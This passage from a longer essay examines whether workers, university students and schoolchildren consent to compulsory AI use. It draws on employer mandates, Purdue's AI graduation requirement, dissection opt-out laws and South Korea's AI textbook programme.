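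The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson challenges the idea that such authority rests on workers' consent. In *Private Government* (2017), she argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. A workplace is a private government when its workers have no say in how managers run it. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss someone for almost any reason the law does not forbid. Few workers negotiate this arrangement, because it applies by default. On her view, the contract shows that the employer has legal power over the worker, but not that the worker has authorised each use of it.

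Economists reply, following Ronald Coase, that a firm could hardly operate if it had to negotiate every instruction, so open-ended authority is part of what a worker sells. Elizabeth Anderson accepts that managers need some discretion but denies that this justifies power without accountability. Coase's argument also supports only instructions that help get the work done, which excludes using AI just to meet a usage target. Duolingo's employees raised the same problem when they asked whether the company wanted AI for its own sake.

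A simple objection to the second premise is that many workers signed their contracts before anyone had thought of the rule. Consent requires adequate information, and an engineer who joined Duolingo in 2019 could not have known that von Ahn would assess her use of chatbots. The employer can answer that she knew tools would change and agreed to that in general terms. But she could expect change without agreeing to every possible change. The employer might add that she stayed after the announcement, but that may be mere acquiescence if she could not afford to leave.

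The second premise is much stronger for people hired after the announcement. An applicant who read von Ahn's memo in May 2025 and took a job anyway knew that reviews would count AI use, even if she didn't know how much. An employer that wants real consent could apply a new requirement to new hires first and give existing staff time to decide.

Elizabeth Anderson's well-known answer to the third premise is that defending employers' power by pointing to the right to quit is like denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. Quitting can mean losing income, seniority and, for many Americans, health insurance. In a response printed in the same book, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that competition for workers gives employers good reason to treat them well. His argument is truer for some workers than for others, and even a sought-after programmer has less bargaining power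 when a company the size of Meta announces 8,000 layoffs, as it did in 2026. The reversals at Duolingo and Meta help objectors by giving them at least two large employers that say they no longer grade people on AI use. Still, the fact that workers could escape a rule by quitting does not show that those who stay agree with it.

The fourth premise holds for software that transcribes meetings, but not for a tool that takes over part of the thinking in someone's job. The employer may also want such a tool in order to employ fewer people. Von Ahn's memo included AI use in performance reviews, limits on new hiring and a plan to stop using contractors, so employees could reasonably have wondered whether they were helping to automate their own jobs. The employer can correctly reply that looms and spreadsheets also automated people's work, but that means only that AI is not the first tool to raise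 the problem.

There is some evidence that people experience help from AI differently. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 working adults to imagine getting help with a client presentation from a colleague or from ChatGPT, either on request or unprompted. Unprompted help felt more threatening to their sense of being good at their job, and those who felt threatened were less willing to accept it. Help from ChatGPT felt more threatening than help from a colleague, even when people had asked for it. In a second experiment with 571 people, it made no significant difference whether the AI offered to help or went ahead without asking. The results are weak evidence against the fourth premise, because the situations were imagined and AI was compared with a colleague, not with a spreadsheet. They do suggest that an employer should expect resistance to an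 assistant that staff cannot switch off, even if its suggestions are good.

The argument is most convincing for a recent hire who knew the rule, has other offers and must use AI for routine work. For someone who joined ten years ago and must now use AI for decisions she was hired to make, the argument shows that her employer probably has the legal power to give the order, but not that she consented.

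### How pressure and visibility change use

In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) found that people used AI less when an evaluator could see whether they were using it, though employers tend to assume they will use it more. In July 2025, he hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort images into categories. They gave an initial answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR specialist would help choose 30% of them for a second job at double the pay. For a randomly chosen control group, the specialist saw only each worker's accuracy. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and the workers knew this.

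Workers in the control group switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. Among workers whose reliance on AI was visible to the HR specialist, the figure was 26.2%, about 14% lower. These workers were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%, because they rejected some good advice. They spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no better, and they were no more selective about when to follow the AI.

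These workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge candidates on how accurate they were likely to be in the same task with the same AI help. They still held back from using AI, apparently because they feared that relying on it would make them look unsure of their judgement. Almog also let workers choose which trait their public feedback would emphasise. When the feedback would show whether their AI use was above or below average, the share who chose confidence in their judgement more than doubled. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good track record did not reduce the effect.

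Their fear was reasonable. When Almog rehired some of the workers and had them rate one another, they marked people down for using AI, even though their own pay depended only on picking an accurate partner. Three extra uses of the AI's advice lowered a person's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

At MedTech, where managers could also see the logs, use rose after the company set a target. The difference is probably that MedTech's staff knew the company wanted a high count, while Almog's freelancers suspected that a high count would look bad. A firm that tracks AI use without explaining why may therefore discourage some employees who would like to use it, while others inflate their totals in case a target follows. Employers also have an argument for mandates beyond their rights under the contract, because using AI no longer suggests a lack of confidence if everyone has to use it.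 However, Almog did not test a mandate, and a 30-minute job for a stranger differs in many ways from working for years under the same manager.

What managers communicate seems to matter in permanent jobs too. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analysed Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees from 2023 to early 2026. Those who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least several times a week. Without a clear strategy, frequent use was associated with slightly more burnout (0.115 standard deviations, or roughly the difference between the 50th and 55th percentiles).

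In Makridis's main figures, a clear strategy offsets only 0.074 of the 0.115 association with burnout, leaving a slight positive link, although he writes that it tends to reverse the association. The pattern is similar among people who changed jobs. The finding on engagement, meaning how involved people feel in their work, is better supported. Frequent use was linked to higher engagement where the strategy was clear, but had almost no link with engagement where it was unclear. This difference persisted when Makridis compared the same people over time, though it shrank from 0.213 to 0.064 standard deviations. The surveys cannot show that clear communication caused the benefit, since contented employees may be more inclined to describe their employer's strategy as clear. A clear strategy is also different from a mandate, because an employer can explain what AI is for and still let people decline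 it, or impose a quota without explaining anything.

In an interview for Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI at work*, Arvind Karunakaran, who studies work and technology at Stanford University, describes a study he and his colleagues did of a corporate law firm that introduced a language model for its paralegals. In one division, managers presented the model as a way to work faster, and people lost interest as soon as it produced a wrong contract clause. In another, managers presented it as a way to take on more complex work, and the paralegals tried to understand why it made mistakes and shared what they learned. Karunakaran says that a message about productivity alone makes people wonder whether their group will still have jobs in a few years.

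However, the firm had trouble delivering the better work it had promised. When paralegals who had learned the tool tried to do legal research or join client meetings, junior attorneys saw them as intruding and didn't want them there. Paralegals who took up the tool because of that promise had agreed based on information that turned out to be partly wrong. Karunakaran describes what he observed without giving numbers, and the firm persuaded paralegals more than it compelled them.

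In a survey of 2,257 employees, mostly analysts, consultants and managers, those with more autonomy and more varied work were more likely to use AI (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026, *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*). Autonomy gives people room to experiment, but senior staff also reported more of it, so seniority may explain part of the link. If autonomy itself encourages people to use AI, a strict quota could reduce the willingness it is meant to create.

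AI use can burden employees even when it is voluntary. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work*, by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, describes eight months of research at an American technology company with about 200 employees. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Counts writes that the initial excitement became harder to sustain. An employee who gladly agreed to try the tools in the first month might not have agreed to the longer days that followed, and with no rule to object to, she would have had to raise the matter herself.

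## Purdue's AI graduation requirement and students who object

Students who enrol at a university agree to study some things they did not choose, so a university has a better claim to require AI than most employers do. A university can also impose a heavier penalty than a lost raise, because a student who does not meet a degree requirement cannot graduate.

Purdue's trustees approved an "AI working competency" graduation requirement on December 12, 2025, as part of a broader AI strategy the university announced that day. It applies to undergraduates who start at the main campus, in West Lafayette and Indianapolis, from autumn 2026. According to Purdue University's *Purdue unveils comprehensive AI strategy; trustees approve ‘AI working competency’ graduation requirement*, graduates should be able to understand the latest AI tools and use them effectively in their field, recognise and explain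 AI's part in decisions, and adapt to later developments. The trustees left the provost, Patrick Wolfe, to work out the criteria for each discipline with the deans.

Purdue took advice mainly from faculty and employers. It set up a working group in summer 2025, and the University Senate, which represents the faculty, advised through its curriculum council. Wolfe also asked every college to create a standing board of employers to help revise the criteria each year. Students had a smaller part. One student, Reagan Koester, sits on the Board of Trustees and supported the requirement. In a report by Horton (2025) for Indiana public radio, she called AI "the new calculator". Haley Oliver-Jischke, the senior vice provost in charge of the change, has described talking to "some of our top students" about AI at work. Such conversations are a sensible way to learn how employers use AI, but they are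 poorly suited to finding out who objects to it.

Purdue also signed a partnership with Google in late December. Wolfe told the Senate that the partnership underpins the whole effort and will give graduating seniors Google-certified training, according to Purdue's *University Senate Newsletter* (2026). Purdue's dean of science says the focus is not on any one tool.

### What Purdue students must do

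An undergraduate must pass one approved course, worth one to four of the 120 credit hours in a degree. By April 1, less than four months after the trustees' vote, Purdue had 22 such courses and had revised more than 300 plans of study to include them, according to its *Purdue’s AI competency graduation requirement begins in every undergraduate degree program*. Purdue's *Expected Outcomes* lists six skills, only one of which plainly calls for hands-on use of AI, and a course qualifies if its learning outcomes match at least four of the six.

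| Skill, in brief | Can a student show it without using AI? |
|---|---|
| Support decisions with insights from AI | Yes, if the instructor supplies the AI's output |
| Employ and compare current AI technologies | No |
| Identify what AI can and cannot do in the field | Yes, from published tests and worked examples |
| Evaluate new developments and plan to keep pace with them | Mostly, though the plan assumes that the field will go on using AI |
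| Communicate clearly about AI use and the choices around it | Yes, including a choice not to use it |
| Recognise ethical principles, trade-offs and consequences | Yes |

A course may leave out any two of these skills, including "employ and compare," so a student could pass a qualifying course without ever prompting a model. On paper, then, Purdue's competency requirement does not make students use AI, which is looser than the trustees' statement that graduates should use the latest tools.

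Individual courses may demand more. Students in the food-science course develop and present "AI-enabled solutions", and the finance course teaches them to apply AI tools. *Purdue Made AI a Graduation Requirement. 331 Degree Programs Had to Change* (Goryachev, 2026), which draws partly on the student newspaper, reports that students in an introductory botany course use AI to model flower structures. A sociology course called AI Literacy looks easier for an objector. Oliver-Jischke told The Washington Times (2026) that it involves many essays and research papers, for which a student "could use AI" to look for references. The course has room for 2,500 students, so an objector could probably get a place. But if her major also requires the botany course, taking sociology will not exempt her from the AI modeling there.

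Purdue says the requirement is less about operating AI, which most students have already tried, than about thinking critically and deciding whether AI suits a particular task. This is compatible with asking students to use the latest tools, since a doctor has to know a drug well to know when to withhold it. But students can practise that judgement only if they can earn full marks for answering "I would not use AI here", and an assignment that requires an AI-enabled product rules that answer out.

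### Exemptions and other routes

Purdue's core-curriculum rules contain no opt-out for students who object to AI. Under the guidelines in Purdue University's *Academic Advisors*, course exemptions have not counted towards core requirements since 2014. That rule was about students whom programmes excused for good school grades or test scores, so its drafters presumably did not have conscientious objectors in mind. Read literally, though, it would also stop a department from excusing an objector.

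She has a few ways to avoid a particular course. Purdue accepts transfer credit if its curriculum council agrees that the other university's course meets the same criteria, so she could look for one that teaches about AI entirely through reading and writing. Her adviser would need to submit the syllabus, and she would probably have to pay for the course. Credit by examination also counts if the exam corresponds to an approved Purdue course. She could also enrol at one of Purdue's regional campuses, which the requirement does not yet cover.

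The easiest option for a student who objects to using AI is to ask her instructor for a different assignment. Purdue's 2024 *Guidance on the Use of AI in Teaching and Learning* lets each instructor decide when students may use AI. It covers students who use AI without permission but not those who decline to use it. Purdue's newer advice for engineering instructors does address students who resist AI. It calls their concerns "healthy and real" and recommends discussing who could be harmed, who remains accountable and when AI is out of proportion to the task, but it does not recommend offering these students other work. It also describes a paradox, that "we need the most skeptical to use AI" so that they can guide its ethical applications. An instructor who follows this advice may therefore treat a student's good objections as a reason for her to use AI.

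Some universities have a formal procedure for such conflicts. The University of Utah adopted one after Christina Axson-Flynn, a Mormon acting student, sued because her teachers insisted that she swear in class exercises. A federal appeals court allowed her case to proceed in 2004, and the university settled. Under the policy, students may ask an instructor to change course content that conflicts with their sincerely held core beliefs, but the instructor may refuse if the content is reasonably related to a legitimate teaching goal. A similar rule at Purdue would guarantee objectors a hearing but not an exemption.

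Purdue met one condition of consent, information, better than MedTech or Duolingo did. It exempted current undergraduates and announced the requirement months before the usual May deadline for new students to accept a place, so anyone who objected strongly could still go elsewhere. However, Purdue did not finish approving the courses until April, so for most of that time applicants could not tell whether they would have to use AI or only study it.

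### Requirements at other universities

Ohio State University's AI Fluency programme began with the class of 2029, a year before Purdue's plan, which Purdue called the first of its kind in the country. According to Ohio State University's *AI Fluency*, all undergraduates learn generative AI skills in a compulsory first-year seminar and take part in workshops, and a further course called Unlocking Generative AI is open to every major. The programme aims to make students "bilingual", fluent both in their subject and in applying AI to it. Because everyone takes the same seminar, an objector cannot avoid it by choosing another course, as she might at Purdue. The description mentions no opt-out. Each part of the programme may involve little AI use, but it is harder to show fluency without using the tool than to show critical judgement.

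Indiana University's business school requires more AI coursework than Purdue does. Starting this year, its first-year students must take one AI course in the autumn and another in the spring, according to Indiana Public Media's *IU, Purdue add AI requirements to curriculum ahead of new school year* (2026). The first teaches prompt-writing and includes a conversational AI agent that helps students as they work. The second covers the risks of AI and how to build AI agents.

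By contrast, Boston University's English faculty voted in September 2026 that English majors must be able to produce writing that is "sustained, original, and generated without the assistance of AI", as Agraz (2026) reports in *Boston University Adds AI-Free Writing Requirement for English Majors*. The department has not yet explained how it will assess this. The rule applies to the major, and instructors still decide whether students may use AI in particular assignments. The university also runs a course on writing with AI, so an English major could learn to write both with and without it.

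This requirement, too, is hard for some students to meet. Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, argues that many disabled students learn with the tools that universities now treat as a threat to academic integrity. For example, a student with dyslexia may rely on AI to turn her dictated notes into clean text. She needs an accommodation, and the department has to decide whether help with spelling and layout counts as help with writing. A student who wants to use AI only because it is faster has a much weaker complaint, since she chose a degree whose main purpose is to teach her to write.

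### Whether AI is the outcome or the means

In *When students conscientiously object to using AI* (Times Higher Education, November 2026), Guy Curtis of the University of Western Australia argues that educators should ask whether using AI is a learning outcome or merely a tool before they make it compulsory in an assessment.

Suppose a finance instructor tells students to have a chatbot draft a two-page report on whether a supermarket chain can repay its debts, then correct the draft and hand it in. If the aim is to teach them to judge a borrower, the instructor will give marks for choosing the right figures from the accounts, noticing leases left out of the headline debt figure, and reaching a conclusion that the evidence supports. None of this requires a chatbot, so a student who objects can write the report herself from the same accounts, and the instructor can mark it in the same way.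 Because she will probably take longer, the instructor might accept a shorter report. The instructor should not take off marks because her prose is less polished than a chatbot's.

If the aim is to teach students to supervise AI, part of the assignment still has an equivalent. When the marks are for catching the chatbot's errors, the instructor can give the objector a draft that a model has already written to check against the accounts. She then does the same checking as her classmates without using the chatbot herself. But there is no equivalent if the marks are for giving the model the right documents, noticing when it goes wrong and correcting it, because the skill consists of using the tool. An essay on how to do this would be poor evidence that she could do it. The instructor must excuse her from that learning outcome, let her meet a different one, or require her to use the tool.

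An instructor can check whether using AI is part of an assignment's intended outcome by deleting "using AI" from the marking scheme and seeing whether any marks disappear. In the first version, none do. At Boston, deleting "without the assistance of AI" would remove the whole requirement, so the absence of AI is part of the outcome. The result is mixed for Purdue's six skills, but a course needs only four of them, so Purdue could let an objector replace "employ and compare" with another skill without changing its standard.

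A substitute assignment also has to fit the student's objection. Checking a draft that a chatbot has already written suits a student who does not want a company to store her queries. It also suits one who does not want to hand over her judgement, because the whole task is to judge the draft. A student who worries about losing skill would be happier writing the report herself, which gives her more practice than her classmates get. A student who wants nothing to do with the AI industry might refuse both the chatbot and its draft, although reading an existing draft uses almost no extra electricity.

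The answer also depends on who defines the outcomes. A university that wants everyone to use AI can make using it a required outcome and then truthfully say that no alternative exists. Curtis's distinction therefore helps an objector only if the university must also explain why a graduate in that field needs to be able to use AI and not just understand it.

### Reasons for making AI use compulsory

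Purdue's main reason for the requirement is employment. Wolfe says he wants the university to stay in "absolute lockstep" with what employers need. Nir Kshetri, a management professor, told the Washington Times that unemployment among American graduates aged 23 to 27 rose from 3.25% in 2019 to 4.59% in 2025. He attributed this to AI's effect on entry-level jobs, and thinks graduates now need more than basic knowledge of AI. The rise might have other causes, and if AI is removing entry-level jobs, a course in AI will not necessarily bring them back.

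Employers do want AI skills, but demand varies by industry. Oliver-Jischke says that 75% of Purdue's students major in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so many are heading for fields where AI use is already common. Gallup found that daily use is still uncommon in most other industries. The tools will also change considerably before the first students under the requirement graduate in 2030. Purdue accepts this and plans to keep revising the criteria, but a first-year student who passes the course this autumn won't have to take it again. Nobody yet knows whether the requirement works. Goryachev reports that Purdue is developing ways to measure whether students' critical thinking improves.

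An objector can reply that if she ends up less employable, the loss is hers. Universities don't usually accept this argument. They require statistics or a foreign language because 18-year-olds are poor judges of what they will need at 30, and many graduates are later glad of it. If universities may require statistics, disliking AI is no better a reason for an exemption than disliking statistics. But some students think using AI is wrong, and few people think that about calculating a standard deviation. The comparison is therefore a stronger justification for denying an exemption to a student who finds AI tedious than to one who finds it immoral.

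A second reason is equal access. If AI training is optional, confident students and those who can pay for better models will gain the most, while others may stay away because they assume it is not for them. A compulsory course reaches everyone if the university pays for the tools. Zach Kinzler, who works for the AI platform BoodleBox, warned in the Washington Times that poorer universities might copy the language of Purdue's requirement without the infrastructure behind it, and so widen the gap. Equal access is a good argument for free accounts and for teaching AI in class time, but a weaker one against an opt-out, because a student who knowingly turns down the training she is offered does not lack access. A university could enrol everyone by default and ask students who opt out to explain briefly why, which would keep most of those who were only unsure of themselves.

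The third reason, that students cannot judge what they have not tried, is partly true. Someone who formed her opinion of chatbots in 2023 would badly underestimate what they can do now, and seeing one solve a problem she found hard would teach her more than reading about them. But trying AI for an afternoon would be enough to correct that mistake, so the argument does not support a semester of compulsory use. It also does not address objections unrelated to how well AI performs. Using a chatbot does not show a student how much water a data centre consumes, and experiments can show whether relying on AI weakens her abilities better than her own impressions can.

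Some universities already separate knowing about AI from using it. *Unpacking Gen-AI*, from Curtin University in Australia, tells students that they may learn about generative AI and then object to using it, but that ignoring it completely would be unwise. The four-campus University of Missouri System's *Required Use of Gen AI* (2025) goes further, advising instructors who require AI to offer students with ethical objections other assignments with an equal chance of success.

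### What the dissection laws suggest

American schools have dealt with a similar conflict over dissection for about 40 years. In 1985, Florida passed the first law allowing pupils to decline to dissect animals, and well over a dozen states now have such a law or policy. California passed its law in 1988, after Jenifer Graham, a high-school student, refused to dissect a frog and sued her school district.

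Under California's law, a pupil with a moral objection to harming animals may decline to take part in work that harms them, with a note from a parent. Her reason need not be religious. If the teacher believes an adequate alternative is possible, the teacher and pupil may agree on another project that teaches the same material. The project must take comparable time and effort, and the teacher may not make it harder as a punishment. The pupil still has to pass the course's exams, but if an exam itself involves harming animals, she may ask for a different one. Teachers must tell pupils about these rights at the start. Purdue could copy nearly all of these rules, leaving out the parent's note.

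The laws have not obviously harmed the teaching of biology. In a 2021 review of 50 studies, Zemanova and Knight found that in about 90% of the studies, students who learned with models, software and other humane methods did at least as well as those who used animals. This supports Curtis's distinction. In school biology, dissection is usually a means of learning anatomy, and a pupil can learn from a model where a frog's liver is.

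The dissection precedent only partly fits AI requirements. A course on using AI is closer to surgical training, where a student who never operates has not learned the job. Dissection also takes up a few lessons in one subject, while universities such as Ohio State want to include AI throughout the degree, so an objector might need a dozen substitutes instead of one. California's dissection law covers schools but not universities, and it depends on the teacher believing that a good alternative exists. An instructor who thinks students have to use AI to understand it will seldom believe that.

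Still, the dissection laws address a common worry that everybody will want an exemption. A pupil who declines to dissect has to do an equal amount of other work, so she can't avoid work by opting out. The same rule would suit AI even better, since the student who writes her own finance report without AI is likely to do more work than her classmates.

### Teachers who refuse to assign AI

Some of the people expected to teach with AI also object to it. In its July 2025 report *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions*, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a professional association and union, called for more faculty control over AI policy and a right to opt out. The AAUP had surveyed about 500 members, and 71% said that administrators led discussions of AI with little meaningful input from faculty, staff or students. People with a grievance may have been more likely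 to answer, so the share across all American faculty could be lower. Also in July 2025, educators in several countries published an open letter refusing to adopt generative AI in their teaching.

Resistance has since become more public. *How to navigate AI adoption* (McLean, 2026) describes waves of student protest against universities' AI policies, and students joined nationwide walkouts to "freeze AI" on October 20, 2026. Much of this resistance is to institutions' own use of AI rather than to requirements that students use it. At Columbia University, students and faculty objected to an AI voice reading out graduates' names, and at Emory University they objected to AI surveillance cameras, which are much harder for students to opt out of than a chatbot.

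Individual teachers often have more room to refuse than their students do. Purdue University Northwest, a regional campus, has no general policy on AI and supports instructors' freedom to choose their own teaching technology, according to its *FSD 25-15 Guidance on use of AI in Teaching and Learning* (2026). On the main campus, a course joins the approved list only after a faculty member nominates it, so a professor who objects to AI can choose not to nominate hers. That freedom may shrink, because Purdue is rewriting its guidance and Wolfe told the Senate in January that having different AI rules in each class does not serve students.

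Academic freedom protects how a professor discusses her subject, but the faculty as a whole normally decides what a degree contains. If a department asks a professor who objects to AI to teach a course already on the list, she cannot drop an agreed outcome because she dislikes it. If AI is only a means, she can teach the same outcome without it, and the department has little reason to object. If operating AI is the outcome, her students would miss something they need to graduate, so a colleague should teach that part. The department could usually arrange this by swapping courses, with little inconvenience to anyone. She might also ask for a religious accommodation, which an administrator at the University of Kentucky received (Golden, 2026, *U of Kentucky grants employee religious exemption from AI use*), but a professor whose objection is purely educational would have to persuade her colleagues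 instead. Boston's English faculty did so by a vote, and their students now have to comply with the result.

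## South Korea's AI textbooks and consent for schoolchildren

In 2023 South Korea's government planned to make AI textbooks standard for millions of schoolchildren. A student who dislikes Purdue's requirement can apply to another university, but a nine-year-old has to attend school and is too young to decide most things about her education. The government made the books optional two months before the launch, and they lost their legal status as textbooks after one semester.

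### What the government planned

In *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안(안)* (2023), the Education Ministry planned to introduce the textbooks in mathematics, English and informatics in 2025, and in most other subjects by 2028. The ministry left out the first two years of primary school, as well as ethics, music, art and physical education, which it saw as subjects for developing character and feeling.

Each textbook was a web application that tested what a pupil understood, recommended exercises and offered an AI tutor. One sample screen showed a third-grader that he had got 92% of his two-digit additions right but only 55% of his subtractions, and that he needed to work on borrowing. The teacher's screen sorted the class into faster and slower groups and suggested work for each. Parents also had a screen. The ministry argued that one teacher cannot tutor a whole class individually, and hoped that software could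 do some of this tutoring and reduce what families spend on private tuition.

To do this, the software needed a lot of data. The plan listed study times, wrong answers, skipped topics and minutes of activity after logging in, along with the pupil's sex, region and answers to surveys about mood. The ministry also wanted to link these records to national test results and to data from the rest of the child's education. A parent might welcome the help with subtraction but object to the linked records, and the plan offered no way to accept only the help.

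Under the plan, schools could choose only which publisher's books to use. In October 2023, the ministry told publishers that every school would have to adopt the books.

### The objections of parents and teachers

In May 2024, parents petitioned the National Assembly to postpone the textbooks. They argued that more dependence on devices could harm children's learning and eyesight, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Opposition Petition Emerges*. More than 56,000 people signed, enough to send the petition to the Assembly's education committee. Asia News Network's *AI textbooks turmoil continues ahead of implementation in South Korea* reported that the minister acknowledged the concerns and promised to communicate with everyone involved. In November the ministry dropped Korean and home economics from the plan and delayed social studies and science until 2027.

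That month, the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union and several civic groups sued the minister for abuse of authority, partly because the books were compulsory, according to Rest of World. Critics also said the ministry was rushing. Kang Kyung-sook, an opposition lawmaker, told the Assembly that paper textbooks take 18 months to develop, nine to review and six to prepare for schools, while the AI textbooks got 12, three and three months.

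State auditors later upheld much of this criticism. Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* reports that the ministry had decided on the programme in seven internal meetings. The ministry then held 22 meetings and forums, but never asked pupils, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the books, or whether to make them compulsory. Yet its own plan had cited United Nations guidance on giving weight to children's views about digital policy, and had proposed workshops where pupils and parents would help design the software.

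The Assembly voted in December 2024 to downgrade the textbooks, but the acting president vetoed the bill. In January 2025, the ministry backed down and let each school decide for a year whether to use them. Asia Business Daily's *If AI Textbook Adoption Rate Is Low, Special Support Cut?* reports that the union then claimed regions where fewer than 15% of schools adopted the books would lose special grants, which the ministry denied. If the union was right, schools were still under an AI mandate, because refusing would have cost their region money.

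### How much pupils used the textbooks

About a third of schools had adopted at least one AI textbook when term began in March 2025. The Sun Malaysia's *30% of South Korean elementary schools using AI textbooks* gives the ministry's count as 3,870 of 11,932. Rest of World put the share for the first semester at 37%.

Adoption depended on where a family lived. In conservative Daegu, 98% of schools used an AI textbook in at least one subject, compared with 8% in more liberal Sejong, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education*. Letting schools choose therefore gave individual parents little choice. Parents who objected to the books in Daegu, or wanted them in Sejong, would have struggled to find a suitable school.

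Even in schools that had opted in, few pupils used the books regularly. The auditors found that, from March to May, an average of 60% of pupils never logged in and only 8.1% used the software on more than ten days. In a survey of 513 English and mathematics teachers at these schools, 85.5% had never used the software or had stopped. Their most common reason, given by 53%, was that it was a digital copy of the paper textbook with little added benefit.

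These pupils and teachers had no usage target to meet, unlike MedTech's employees, so the low numbers probably reflect demand fairly well. They are a less reliable measure of how many people objected on principle. Ko Ho-dam, a high-school student on Jeju Island, told Rest of World that he had been curious about the textbooks, but technical problems delayed his classes and the lessons did not match his level. Many teachers also had little preparation.

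Some teachers liked the books. Kim Cha-myung, who teaches in a primary school near Seoul, said they saved time and helped struggling pupils. In a survey by the publishers and their trade association, more than 75% of teachers who actively used the books found them useful, according to Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025). But that figure leaves out most teachers, because they had given up on the software, and the publishers were campaigning to save it at the time.

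### The change in the law and what followed

On August 4, 2025, after a change of president, the Assembly passed the downgrade again. Choi (2025) reports in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* that the law now limits textbooks to printed books and e-books, and excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology". Schools may still use the software as supplementary material, but they lost the financial support that came with textbook status.

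One forecast that month put use in the next semester at 2% or 3%, with subscription fees roughly doubling to 100,000 won, or about $70 (Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'*). For the autumn, 2,095 schools (19%) signed up, about half the earlier number but far more than forecast, so a substantial minority of schools wanted the books even without official backing. The sign-ups don't show whether pupils used the books any more than before.

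The programme had cost the government more than 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million), including equipment and teacher training. Publishers had invested about 800 billion won more. The ministry expected annual subscription fees to rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion in 2028 if the programme continued. The auditors criticised the ministry for passing these fees on to regional education offices without consulting them.

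Publishers had relied on the mandate, and some sued when it ended. In July 2026 a Seoul court dismissed a suit by two of them, Chunjae and YBM, against the decision to let schools choose (이데일리 (2026), *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하*). The dismissal was a *gakha*, meaning that the court did not rule on the merits. In August it dismissed Chunjae's suit over the ministry's fee notice in the same way (박 (2026), *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*). *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박 (2026)) reports that by late November several publishers had cut developers and other staff, and a bill to support the education-technology industry had stalled.

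The ministry has since turned from teaching with AI textbooks to developing textbooks about AI, which pupils could use without giving a company any data. Teachers are writing the books for 16 courses, and schools will start using them in March 2028, according to 교육부's *인공지능(AI) 교과, 교원이 주도하여 교육자료부터 인정교과서까지 만든다* (2026).

Teachers still use AI in schools. In a survey of 1,659 teachers published in September 2026, 62.9% used generative AI in their lessons and assessments (Financial News' *6 out of 10 teachers use generative AI* (2026)). Some may only use it to prepare worksheets. But where pupils use it too, a parent who fought the official textbooks may find it harder to object, because there is no single national policy to petition against.

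### Who decides for a child

A child in a compulsory school lacks the full capacity to consent and cannot leave, so someone else has to decide for her, and there are three candidates.

Parents know their child best and usually care most about her, but some are badly informed, and some want things for her that she would not choose for herself. Teachers know what the class is meant to learn and see how the tool works, but they also have 30 children to manage and may have been ordered to use it. The state can check a product's safety and make sure that poor children get the same chances as rich ones. But the South Korean state also promoted the programme, and because it had announced a national launch, it was badly placed to judge on a child's behalf whether she should take part.

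Children's views should count for more as they get older. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to give those views weight according to age and maturity. Korea's first AI textbooks were for children aged about eight to 16. An eight-year-old can usefully report that the tablet gives her a headache, but she cannot judge how a permanent record of her mistakes might affect her at 25. A 16-year-old can understand most of what her parents can, and a school that overrides her objection needs nearly as good a reason as Purdue needs to override a student's.

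### The right to an open future

In his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, Joel Feinberg argued that some rights belong to a child "in trust". She cannot exercise them yet, but adults can violate them now by ensuring that she never will. For example, a baby cannot walk, but someone who injures her legs has already violated her right to walk where she likes. On this view, parents and teachers should avoid closing off important options before a child is old enough to choose among them.

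A supporter of AI in schools could say that a girl who leaves school unable to use AI will find many careers closed to her, and that her parents have no right to make that choice for her. The argument is strongest for a child with no computer at home. Kim Jong-hee of Dong-A Publishing told Rest of World that the textbooks could help disabled pupils, those in rural areas and those whose families speak little Korean.

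An opponent could reply that a child who lets software do her writing may never learn to write well alone, and that this would limit her future more than not knowing how to use this year's chatbot. The experiments in the next section test how much AI harms such learning. Data about a child can also narrow her future. The ministry's sample screen for parents recommended careers for a pupil who was good at English conversation. Such a recommendation might reveal a possibility nobody had noticed, or it might persuade a family to settle a ten-year-old's career path based on a few quizzes.

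Feinberg's test helps most when one choice is harder to reverse than the other. A child who first uses AI at 14 can probably catch up within months, especially as the tools will have changed since she was nine, but it is harder to make up for not having learned to write a paragraph or subtract by that age. The test therefore favours waiting to introduce AI to young children, unless a tool demonstrably helps them learn the basics, and teaching it to teenagers. It does not support a parent who wants her child to know nothing about AI at 18.

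The philosopher Claudia Mills has pointed out that nobody can keep every option open, since time spent on the violin can't be spent on football. So Feinberg's principle can rule out a few extreme choices, but a school can't use it to decide how many minutes of AI tutoring are too many.

### Who consents to the collection of data

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. In schools, parents often never see the request. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has long advised that a school may consent in the parents' place if the company uses the data only for education and not for other commercial purposes. A teacher who signs up a class of 25 children for an AI reading tutor may therefore be consenting on behalf of all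 their parents.

This arrangement rests on the commission's guidance. The commission declined to add the school exception to its COPPA rule when it revised the rule in 2025, but it said that companies generally need separate parental consent to disclose children's data to others for training AI. It also enforces the requirement that companies use the data only for educational purposes. In 2023 it obtained a $6 million penalty against Edmodo, a classroom platform that had used children's data for advertising and left schools to handle consent.

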